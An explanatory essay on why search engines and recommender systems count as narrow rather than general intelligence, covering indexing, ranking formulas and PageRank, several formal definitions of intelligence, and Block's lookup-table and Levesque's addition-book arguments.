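# Why a narrow search engine does not count as general intelligence: retrieval, stringing programs together, and general problem solving

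## What does a search engine do, and what do "narrow" and "general" mean?

A web search engine is a program that takes a few typed words and returns a list of existing web pages, ordered by how well they seem to fit those words. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) class it as narrow, even though it covers nearly every subject people write about and often finds a correct answer faster than an expert could. A narrow system is competent only at the tasks its makers prepared it for. General intelligence, by contrast, is roughly the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

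"Narrow" seems an odd label at first for a search engine, which can help with subjects as different as medieval land law and carburettors. Whether the label is fair depends largely on how the search engine turns a query into a list of results.

### From the typed words to the list

In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving results.

Crawling means collecting web pages. The web has no central register, so a program called a crawler starts from pages it already has, extracts their links, fetches whatever those links lead to, and repeats. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), by Google's founders, Brin and Page, describes a prototype that had gathered 24 million pages this way. It also reports that the crawler once tried to fetch an online game as if it were a set of pages, which made garbage messages appear in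 the middle of play. The problem was easy to fix, but the engineers had to fix it themselves because the crawler had no procedure for telling a game from a page.

Indexing turns the pages the crawler has fetched, each a list of words, into an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word. The index is stored as lists because they record only the words that occur in each document, while a full grid of words and documents would be mostly empty. In the example from the lecture slides for Stanford University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a grid of 500,000 words by a million documents would have half a trillion cells, of which at most a billion would mark a word that occurs.

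Suppose the whole web consists of three pages.

| Page | Text | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mend a bicycle puncture | page 2 |
| 2 | Bicycle shops: buy a bicycle, sell a bicycle | page 3 |
| 3 | Bread shops in Paris | page 2 |

In the inverted index, the entry for "bicycle" lists page 1 (once) and page 2 (three times), the entry for "puncture" lists page 1 (once), and the entry for "shops" lists pages 2 and 3. When someone types "bicycle puncture", the engine fetches the entries for those two words and doesn't look at page 3, because neither entry lists it.

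It then has to rank pages 1 and 2. For each query word, a simple scoring rule multiplies the number of times the word occurs on the page by the word's rarity in the whole collection, then adds up the results. Rarity is usually the logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number of pages that contain the word. "Bicycle" occurs on two of the three pages, so its rarity is log₁₀(3/2), about 0.18. "Puncture" occurs on one, so its rarity is log₁₀(3), about 0.48. Page 1 has each word once and scores 0.65. Page 2 has "bicycle" three times and scores 0.53. Page 1 therefore ranks first, although page 2 contains more matching words.

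It doesn't win by much. Had the shop's owner written "bicycle" a fourth time, page 2 would have scored 0.70 and come first. Engineers therefore prefer rules under which repetition counts for less and less. A page at the University of Pennsylvania gives one such rule for the weight of a single word on a single page:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{TF \times IDF \times (K_1 + 1)}{K_1 \times \left((1-b) + b \times NDL\right) + TF}$$

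Here TF is the number of times the word occurs, IDF is its rarity, and NDL is the page's length divided by the average page length. The constant K₁ controls how quickly repeating the word stops raising the score, and b controls how much the score drops for longer pages. With the suggested starting values of K₁ = 2 and b = 0.75, and ignoring "a" and "in", page 1 scores 0.75 and page 2 scores 0.28.

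Matching words was not enough to rank the early web well. In November 1997, according to Brin and Page, only one of the four top commercial search engines returned its own search page among the first ten results for its own name. Their remedy was PageRank, a score that a page earns from the links pointing to it:

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

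T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a constant usually set to 0.85. Each page passes on most of its score, in equal shares, to the pages it links to. One can picture a surfer who clicks on links at random and sometimes gets bored and starts again somewhere else. A page's PageRank, divided by the number of pages, is the chance of finding the surfer there. In the example, no page links to page 1, so it gets the minimum of 0.15, while page 2 gets 1.46 and page 3 gets 1.39.

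The engine must now combine the word score with the link score, and people have to choose how. If the engineers add three tenths of PageRank to the word score, page 1 leads by 0.79 to 0.71. If they add four tenths, page 2 leads by 0.86 to 0.81, and a person with a flat tyre sees the shop first. Nothing in the index shows that the second order is worse. (The 1998 prototype would have dropped page 2 earlier because of another rule people chose, which was to consider only pages containing every word of the query.) Brin and Page called the setting of such weights "something of a black art". Trusted users rated search results for them, and they checked each change to the ranking against the saved ratings.

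Search engines have grown much larger since then. Google says it uses hundreds of factors to judge relevance. One is the searcher's location, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Machine learning now sets many weights that engineers once set by hand. The division of labour between people and data has changed less. People chose the type of input (a query), the type of output (a ranked list drawn from the index) and the goal (relevance, as measured by raters or clicks). The index, the rarity of each word, the link scores and a growing share of the weights come from the data.

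### Ranking without a query

A recommender system ranks items for a person using records of past behaviour, without the person typing a query. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2014) examples of everyday AI include systems that suggest books and albums based on a user's earlier purchases and ratings. Large recommenders usually work in two stages, because a shop with ten million products can't run an elaborate prediction on every one each time a customer opens the site.

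The first stage picks candidates with little computation. If a customer has bought two cycling manuals, the system looks up other customers who bought the same two and collects what else they bought, perhaps a few hundred of the ten million items. In the second stage, a statistical model fitted to the past behaviour of all the shop's customers estimates how likely this customer is to buy each candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by that estimate. If the model gives a £15 repair kit a 9 per cent chance and a £30 touring atlas a 6 per cent chance, the kit comes first. If the managers change the goal to expected revenue, the atlas comes first, at £1.80 against £1.35, although the predictions are the same.

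A recommender learns more of its job than the 1998 search engine did. Nobody has to tell it that cyclists buy atlases, and it may well capture tastes that customers couldn't put into words. But people decided beforehand that it would take in records of behaviour, predict purchases, clicks or viewing times, and output an ordering of the catalogue. It can't use its statistics about readers to explain why sales fell in March, even though it may hold the relevant records.

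### Two meanings of "search"

The textbook chapter *Boolean retrieval* (2008) defines information retrieval as finding material, usually text documents, "that satisfies an information need from within large collections". Web search engines do this, and recommenders do something similar with products instead of documents. The collection has to exist before the search. Google's prototype was an early exception, since it could list a page that had never existed. It indexed the text of links as well as the pages they pointed to, and some links pointed to pages that didn't exist. Brin and Page treated this as a problem and noted that sorting the results made it rare.

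AI researchers also use "search" to mean generating possible solutions and checking them until one meets a goal. Chess programs do this kind of search, called problem-space search, when they work through sequences of moves. Bostrom gives the example of a program looking for a proof in a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference. If the proof is five lines long, the program can generate all 3,125 combinations and check whether each one proves the theorem. For a fifty-line proof, it would have to try about 8.9 × 10³⁴ sequences, more than the fastest supercomputers could check, so a practical program has to use some structure in the problem to avoid trying them all.

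The program generates those candidates as it runs instead of retrieving them from a store, and it may end with a proof that nobody has written down before. A web engine might return the same proof if a mathematician has posted it. The user sees a correct proof either way, but the web engine can return it only because somebody else has already solved the problem.

### What the two labels mean

"Narrow" and "general" compete with an older pair of terms, "weak AI" and "strong AI", which different writers define differently. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, uses it for the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, and "weak AI" for the building of aids to human thought. The two meanings of "strong AI" are distinct because a machine might conceivably handle every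 task a person can without being conscious. The question about search engines concerns what they can do, so it doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. The term caught on after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "narrow AI" for programs that match or exceed humans at a specific useful function that once required human intelligence.

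Chess programs are the standard example of narrow intelligence. A special-purpose algorithm on fast processors was enough to reach grandmaster level, and the resulting program can only play chess. People once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably" in Bostrom's view, that a computer playing at that level would need a high degree of general intelligence, because it would have to learn abstract concepts, think about strategy, and perhaps model its opponent's thinking. Bostrom defines human-level general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. Other researchers have tried to quantify such descriptions, and some doubt that a sharp line divides narrow from general.

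By these definitions, a search engine is narrow, because "narrow" refers to the range of tasks a system can do rather than the range of subjects it covers. A search engine covers about as many subjects as people write about, but its only task is to rank stored pages for a given query. It processes a query about carburettors in the same steps as a query about land law, and adding a million pages on a new subject enlarges the index without enabling the engine to do a new kind of task. If a user asks it to plan a wedding, it returns pages on how to plan a wedding, and the user still has to set the budget, arrange the seating and call the caterer.

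Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Google's search engine was "arguably, the greatest AI system that has yet been built". He doesn't say how he measures greatness, but he probably had practical usefulness in mind, since the remark ends a passage on the AI behind internet services, including spam filters and the automatic approval of card payments. In the next paragraph he divides systems by the range of their cognitive capability and classes essentially everything then in use as narrow. The two judgements are compatible, because a program can serve an enormous number of people by doing one thing well. He adds that many narrow systems contain components, such as classifiers, planners and search algorithms, that might play a role in a future general system. That leaves open how much of the work would lie in the components and how much in whatever joins them.

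### When a language model writes the answer

"Essentially everything" was a fair description in 2014, but it is much harder to defend now, and search products have changed too. By 2026 Google places a written summary above the links for many queries, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run web searches while replying. The summaries and replies come from language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. The system turns the user's question into one or more queries and retrieves pages or passages, much as a classic engine does. It then adds their text to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes a reply, often with links to the pages.

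Unlike a ranked list, a product of this kind can compare two pages that disagree about a date, or apply a tax rule from one page to the salary the user has just mentioned, even if no page on the web contains the resulting figure. It can also produce a false statement that appears on none of the retrieved pages, whereas a false statement in a classic engine's results comes from the pages it returns.

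Combining a search engine with a language model makes it harder to see what the search engine lacks. If the combined product gets the tax right, the model may have worked out the sum, or one of the retrieved pages may have contained an almost identical worked example. It is hard to tell which from the reply alone. Researchers also disagree about how general language models are, so a verdict on the combined product would depend on that dispute.

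A search engine is "classic" if its output is a list of pages that other people wrote, even if it uses language models internally. Google, for example, has used them in its ranking since 2019 to match queries with pages that put the same thing in different words. Such an engine has an index of billions of pages, so a lack of information probably isn't why it lacks general intelligence.

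## By which measures of intelligence does a search engine score low?

In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person already has. A search engine with billions of indexed pages would score very high by that definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether the definition would make a library or the internet intelligent. They think it reasonable to call stored information mere data unless something can use it effectively for a number of purposes.

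Researchers have tried to define that requirement precisely. Legg and Hutter count the goals a system reaches, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute he co-founded also count the resources it uses, and François Chollet measures how much information it needed before it could do the job. Their definitions are explicit enough to apply to a search engine, though none of them scores one.

### Goals reached in many environments

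Legg and Hutter condensed some seventy earlier definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Here, an agent is anything that receives and sends signals, and the environment is whatever it exchanges them with. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Because of the reward, the goal doesn't have to be explained in words, which they point out wouldn't work well with a dog.

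In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins land heads, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is one, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, a guess of two wins 64 per cent of rounds and a guess of one wins only 32 per cent. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it picks the action with the best record so far, and otherwise it acts at random. Given enough rounds with these biased coins, it would win about 61 per cent of them.

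To have a classic search engine play the same game, one could type in the last result as a query and agree on a rule for reading the top page as a guess. The engine would return the same page for the same query every time, because its ranking formula does not take the dollar into account. If that page happened to stand for "one", the engine would win 32 per cent of rounds and never improve.

To get from single games to an overall score, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results in every environment:

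$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent is π, and its universal intelligence is Υ, the Greek capital upsilon. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. Because a short loop can print a string of a trillion zeros, that string has much lower complexity than a long irregular one.

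The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment, and the weight halves with every extra bit of description. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

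A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. The search engine gets full marks at web search, which takes 8 bits to describe, and zero in the other two environments. A mediocre generalist gets half marks in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Search engine adds | Generalist adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| 8 bits (web search) | 0.004 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
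| Total | | 0.004 | 0.080 |

The generalist scores about twenty times as much, although it is only half as good at searching. With realistic numbers, web search would count for far less, because a program describing the web and the people who search it would be very long, and even an environment that takes only 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Nearly all of a real engine's score would come from simple environments in which its fixed replies happened to earn some reward.

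Legg and Hutter also give a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It earns a very high reward at chess, but chess carries little weight in their measure and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They therefore rank it below the table-keeping learner from the coin game, which can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

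That learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because its table doesn't record its previous action. A version whose table goes back two steps succeeds. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings nothing until the next cycle, when it brings sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. Only a version that estimates two rewards ahead will regularly climb. Legg and Hutter argue that each of these agents scores higher than the one before it. The top of their scale is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody could run, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected future.

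A recommender system is closer to the table-keeping learner than to Deep Blue. If the three guesses were products and the dollar were a sale, a recommender would probably soon rank "two" first, provided its engineers let it sometimes try lower-ranked items. It would do badly on the slide if it only predicted the next purchase. So its learning method might earn a modest score, higher than the search engine's. The recommender that a shop installs is a different agent, with fixed inputs and outputs, and it would score very low unless somebody connected it to other things.

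All these scores are estimates, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means a calculation can keep approaching the true value without ever establishing how close it is. As a practical substitute, the 2007 paper suggests generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by the length of the programs.

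K also depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a short built-in command for web search, search might take 3 bits and the other two environments 5 and 8. The engine would then score 0.125, while the generalist would still score 0.080. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reorder agents and that nobody has found an elegant solution, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. In the toy example, the engine overtakes the generalist only when search carries more than half of the total weight. Even someone who thinks every choice of weights is arbitrary can doubt that web search deserves more weight than everything else combined.

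### Counting the cost

In *What is Intelligence?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, builds on the same sentence. It calls an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences "optimization power". MIRI argues that if two agents have equal power but one needs far more resources, the one using fewer resources seems to be optimising more intelligently. It therefore proposes defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used", an idea it credits to Yudkowsky, who called it efficient cross-domain optimisation.

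Yudkowsky illustrates "cross-domain" with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither can do the other's work, but a person who watches both can build a dam and may borrow the honeycomb pattern to strengthen it. He includes "efficient" to deal with cases like natural selection, which produced both the bee and the beaver and so clearly works across domains. It produced them by trying out vast numbers of actual animals, and Yudkowsky considers it extremely stupid by human standards.

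Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by how many times you must halve the set of possible outcomes to leave only those at least as good as the one achieved. Google's 1998 prototype held 24 million pages, so putting the best page first amounts to between 24 and 25 halvings. The engine does this in moments, while a person reading a page a minute without sleep would need about 45 years to get through them all. On this one job the engine has a very high ratio of power to resources, and it would outrank everyone who uses it if Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence didn't require work across domains.

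A search engine can't reason about what people do outside its domain. If the bicycle shop's owner repeats "bicycle" to climb the ranking, the engine can't work out that he wrote the extra words for the formula rather than for cyclists. The engineers have to notice and change the rule. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue. It could consider only moves on the board, so Kasparov could have won easily by kicking the computer off the table if the rules had permitted it.

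It isn't obvious which resources to count. Electricity and computers presumably belong in the calculation, but the results also depend on earlier work by the people who wrote the pages and designed the engine. Yudkowsky suggests that one might count this work too. The search engine then looks much less efficient, but so does a human brain if we count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it.

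There is also no common unit for adding up joules, seconds and engineers' hours. Even with a single resource, dividing ability by the amount used can give odd results. Suppose one program reasons like a nine-year-old on a supercomputer, and another reasons like an eight-year-old on a phone with a thousandth of the computing power. The phone's program scores far higher on this ratio. I suspect most people would call it better engineered but would call the supercomputer's program more intelligent.

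Legg and Hutter object on similar grounds. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would use its smaller brain as a reason to rank it above the person. They regard resource limits as a concern for engineers, not as part of the definition of intelligence.

Other definitions agree with MIRI's. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, quotes Legg and Hutter's definition alongside Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. MIRI admits that its own definition is still vague. It suggests fixing a standard range of preferences and environments, penalizing resource use, and giving more weight to what people care about. Success at science would then count for more than success at abstract art, and success in the solar system for more than success inside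 a black hole.

### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argues that a high score at a known task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its makers can "buy" the score. Chess misleads people because a human who plays well must have learned to, and whatever let them learn chess would have let them learn many other things. A chess program may have acquired its skill another way.

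A system's makers can give it skill by building in knowledge. Chollet imagines an engineer who writes a chatbot by specifying a reply to each possible query. The replies may be excellent, but the engineer did the thinking, and Chollet considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

They can also use data to give a program skill. His example is a program that stores situations together with suitable actions, then responds to a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and repeating its action. This is a kind of learning, and the program can cope with small variations. If its makers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, they can cover the space of situations so densely that some stored case is always close enough, and the program plays superbly. But its ability to handle situations unlike its examples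 still depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, and adding more examples doesn't change that rule.

Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who weren't champions to find reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

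A classic search engine relies on both a formula from its engineers and examples from the web. Like the program with the stored situations, it compares a new input with what it holds and returns the closest matches, so adding pages only makes a close match more likely.

To describe how far a system can go beyond its preparation, Chollet distinguishes several levels of generalisation:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
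|---|---|---|
| None | Cases with no uncertainty left in them | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | A household robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones | Human beings |

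A search engine generalises locally. It can process a query nobody has typed before, so long as the query is a string of words and the desired result is a ranking. Chollet would also distinguish between what is new to the engine and what is new to its developers, who designed it for unfamiliar queries of this type. He uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, and he thinks tests of general intelligence should measure it. His own attempt at such a test is a set of visual puzzles called ARC.

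Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, put Chollet's definition in plain terms. If two agents learn a task equally well, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage to get there. Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

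The average covers the tasks T in a chosen scope, such as the tasks that matter to people. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value somebody places on solving it. C is a curriculum, or course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system solves the task, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

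The main idea is in the fraction, whose three terms Chollet measures relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that solution already present in the system before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. If one learner needs ten lessons and another needs a hundred, the formula counts ten for the first and a hundred for the second. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

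Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. One system has 90 of those bits built in and gets 5 from training, so it has to bridge the other 5. Its fraction is 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.05. A second system has 20 bits built in, gets 30 from training and has to bridge 50, so its fraction is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. If both end up equally skilled, the second scores nineteen times as high.

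The search engine scores low here even at web search, because its makers put in nearly all of the solution beforehand, so P is close to 1 and GD is close to 0. It scores zero on tasks such as planning a wedding, because no training would bring it up to the required skill. Chollet distinguishes the program that performs a task from the process that produced the program, and attributes intelligence only to the process. For a search engine, that process consists of the engineers, who would get most of the credit, and the learning algorithms that set some of the weights.

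Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that the formula for generalisation difficulty (GD) can give a value near 0 or near 1 for the same problem, depending on the programming language. If a solution takes 100 bits and 1 bit is missing, GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the solution takes 1,000,100 bits, 1,000,001 bits are missing, and GD is almost 1.

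The rest of the fraction changes just as drastically. If the language had the other 99 bits built in, P would fall from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Leaving experience aside, the fraction would rise from about 0.01 to about 10,000, and a search engine would score extremely high on the very task its makers prepared it for. Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with as little built-in information as possible. But he adds that the complexities in the formula are uncomputable, and that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of them.

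This is a bigger problem for Chollet's formula as a measure than for his argument about skill that comes from built-in knowledge or training data, which he can make without counting bits. Gurevich thinks the mathematics works better as inspiration than as a foundation. He accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

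### A recommender that never stops learning

If learning matters so much, a recommender system seems to deserve a higher score than a search engine. It updates its predictions with every purchase, and a large one affects what millions of people read, watch and buy. One could fairly argue that few humans learn from so much experience or have so much influence.

A recommender with a hundred million customers has real influence, and on Yudkowsky's account optimisation power consists of steering events. But the recommender is still doing only one job. Its side effects do spread into other domains. If it sells more touring atlases, printers may hire staff and quiet villages may get many more cyclists. But it steers only towards sales, and it has no data on whether the villages are better or worse off.

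The point about learning is stronger. By Legg and Hutter's measure, as the coin game suggests, a recommender's learning method could deserve more credit than Deep Blue. Chollet agrees that a system has to learn to be able to adapt, but denies that learning from data guarantees intelligence. If the shop starts selling tents, the recommender can work out who buys them after enough sales, which is local generalisation. If the manager wants it to set prices or rearrange the warehouse, more purchase data won't help, because engineers would have to give it new inputs, outputs and goals. A new shop assistant could start on either job after a short explanation.

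The recommender's need for so much data also counts against it under Chollet's definition. A shop assistant who has sold a dozen tents may have a fair idea of who wants one. A system that needs ten thousand sales to predict equally well has learned less efficiently, even if it predicts better than the assistant after a million.

### Where the measures disagree

The classic search engine scores low on all three definitions, but other systems would rank differently depending on the definition. For example, a program might master unfamiliar tasks from two or three examples but use a power station's entire output to do it. It would get full credit under Legg and Hutter's definition and under Chollet's basic formula, which counts information, although Chollet mentions that others could also count computation, time, energy and risk. Under MIRI's definition, it would be marked down heavily for the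 energy it uses.

They also disagree about whether humans should set the standard. Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the longest route, and they can barely handle puzzles in four dimensions. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that people care about, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high on that scale compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

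A scope built around human concerns would give web search more weight, because people search the web so often. The added weight would raise the engine's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, but it would make little difference under Chollet's, where the weight multiplies a number that is already close to zero.

The disagreement matters most for a system that has many skills but learned none of them itself. Suppose specialists equip one machine with finished programs for ten thousand tasks, and it can never learn another. A second machine starts with very little, but after an hour's practice it can passably do any of a hundred tasks that nobody prepared it for. Chollet would rank the second machine far higher. MIRI's ranking would depend on whether the specialists' work counts as a resource.

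Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the first machine could score higher, provided it can recognise which task it is facing, because it would collect rewards from the start while the second machine was still practising. This seems to conflict with their remark that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But their formula has no term for how an agent acquired its abilities, and they say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

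## Could a large enough table of stored answers count as intelligent?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. It would talk as well as a person does, but only by looking up each reply. If that machine counts as intelligent, a search engine that now fails on some questions might become intelligent just by adding pages. Block thinks the machine is not intelligent, and that good answers alone therefore can't establish whether something is.

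### Judging a machine by its conversation

Block was arguing against a common reading of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing began with a three-person game, which Proudfoot describes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanges printed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is the man, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he wanted to discuss this instead of whether machines can think, a question he called "too meaningless".

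In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) quotes a simpler version of the test from a 1952 BBC broadcast. A jury questions a machine that pretends to be a man, and the machine passes if the pretence is reasonably convincing. Sometimes the jury questions a real man instead, so that jurors can't just say "machine" every time.

However, juries are easy to fool. Block's example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Juries can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

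Block therefore removes the judge. He assumes for the sake of argument that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

### Block's machine

Suppose a team of programmers has unlimited time and money. They list every conversation two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's lines all make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a line, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with that line, and types the second line. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and types the fourth.

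The machine has to match the whole conversation because people refer back to earlier remarks. If a woman says her name is Ruth and asks twenty minutes later what her name is, a table that matches only her latest line has no way to pick the right reply. Block's table stores separate conversations for each name she might have given. The machine seems to remember her name, but it is looking up a reply that the programmers wrote before the conversation began.

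Block's argument has four steps:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly were enough for intelligence, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not enough, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Most of the dispute is about steps 2 and 3. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". To support this, he describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the two are playing each other. Once we learn this, we no longer think he is a genius, although his moves are as good as before.

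The chess story supports Block less than it seems to. Someone who judges only by behaviour could say that a further test would expose Jones, since he would be helpless against a single grandmaster, whereas Block's machine could handle any further question within the hour.

Some people reject step 3. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post by hal (1999), reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought a giant lookup table no less conscious than an ordinary program that passes the test. His claim is about consciousness, but one could say the same about intelligence and so avoid Block's conclusion.

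Block also considers the objection that he is merely prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He replies that it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He rules out only processing as elementary as the table's. He admits he can't say exactly what the table lacks, but suggests it may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't think he needs a full account, since one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

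### How big would the table be?

Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark, in a branching tree, saves space. But if the questioner speaks half the sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

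In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the same point using addition, which has definite correct answers. He was answering John Searle, who had imagined following a book of instructions to write Chinese replies that looked like a native speaker's, though he understood none of them. Levesque thinks Searle's argument depends on what the book contains.

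In his version, a person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and continues until he reaches the printed sum. The number of entries is

$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

To hold the whole book, every atom in the observable universe would have to store about 10¹²⁰ sums. Levesque allows for 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, but this makes no difference to his argument. Since the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, the person could sort the list first and use a shorter book, but it would still need about 4 × 10¹⁸¹ entries. Storing only part of the original book would not work either. Levesque put the limit of what anyone could then build at about 10²⁰ stored numbers, and the chance of finding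 a random list among that many entries is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains the sums for all hundred pairs of single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. Suppose the list is just 47, 38 and 25. In the right-hand column, 7 and 8 make 15, and another 5 makes 20, so the person writes 0 and carries 2. In the next column, 2, 4, 3 and 2 make 11, so he hands back 110. A version of Book A for three two-digit numbers would need a million entries. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

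Levesque's Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. The person goes down the list, looking up one pair at a time and keeping track of what to carry.

| Book | Stored sums | What the person does | Is he adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | Looks up the whole list at once | No |
| B | 100 | Combines single digits, column by column | Yes |
| C | 10²⁰ | Combines ten-digit numbers, pair by pair | Yes |

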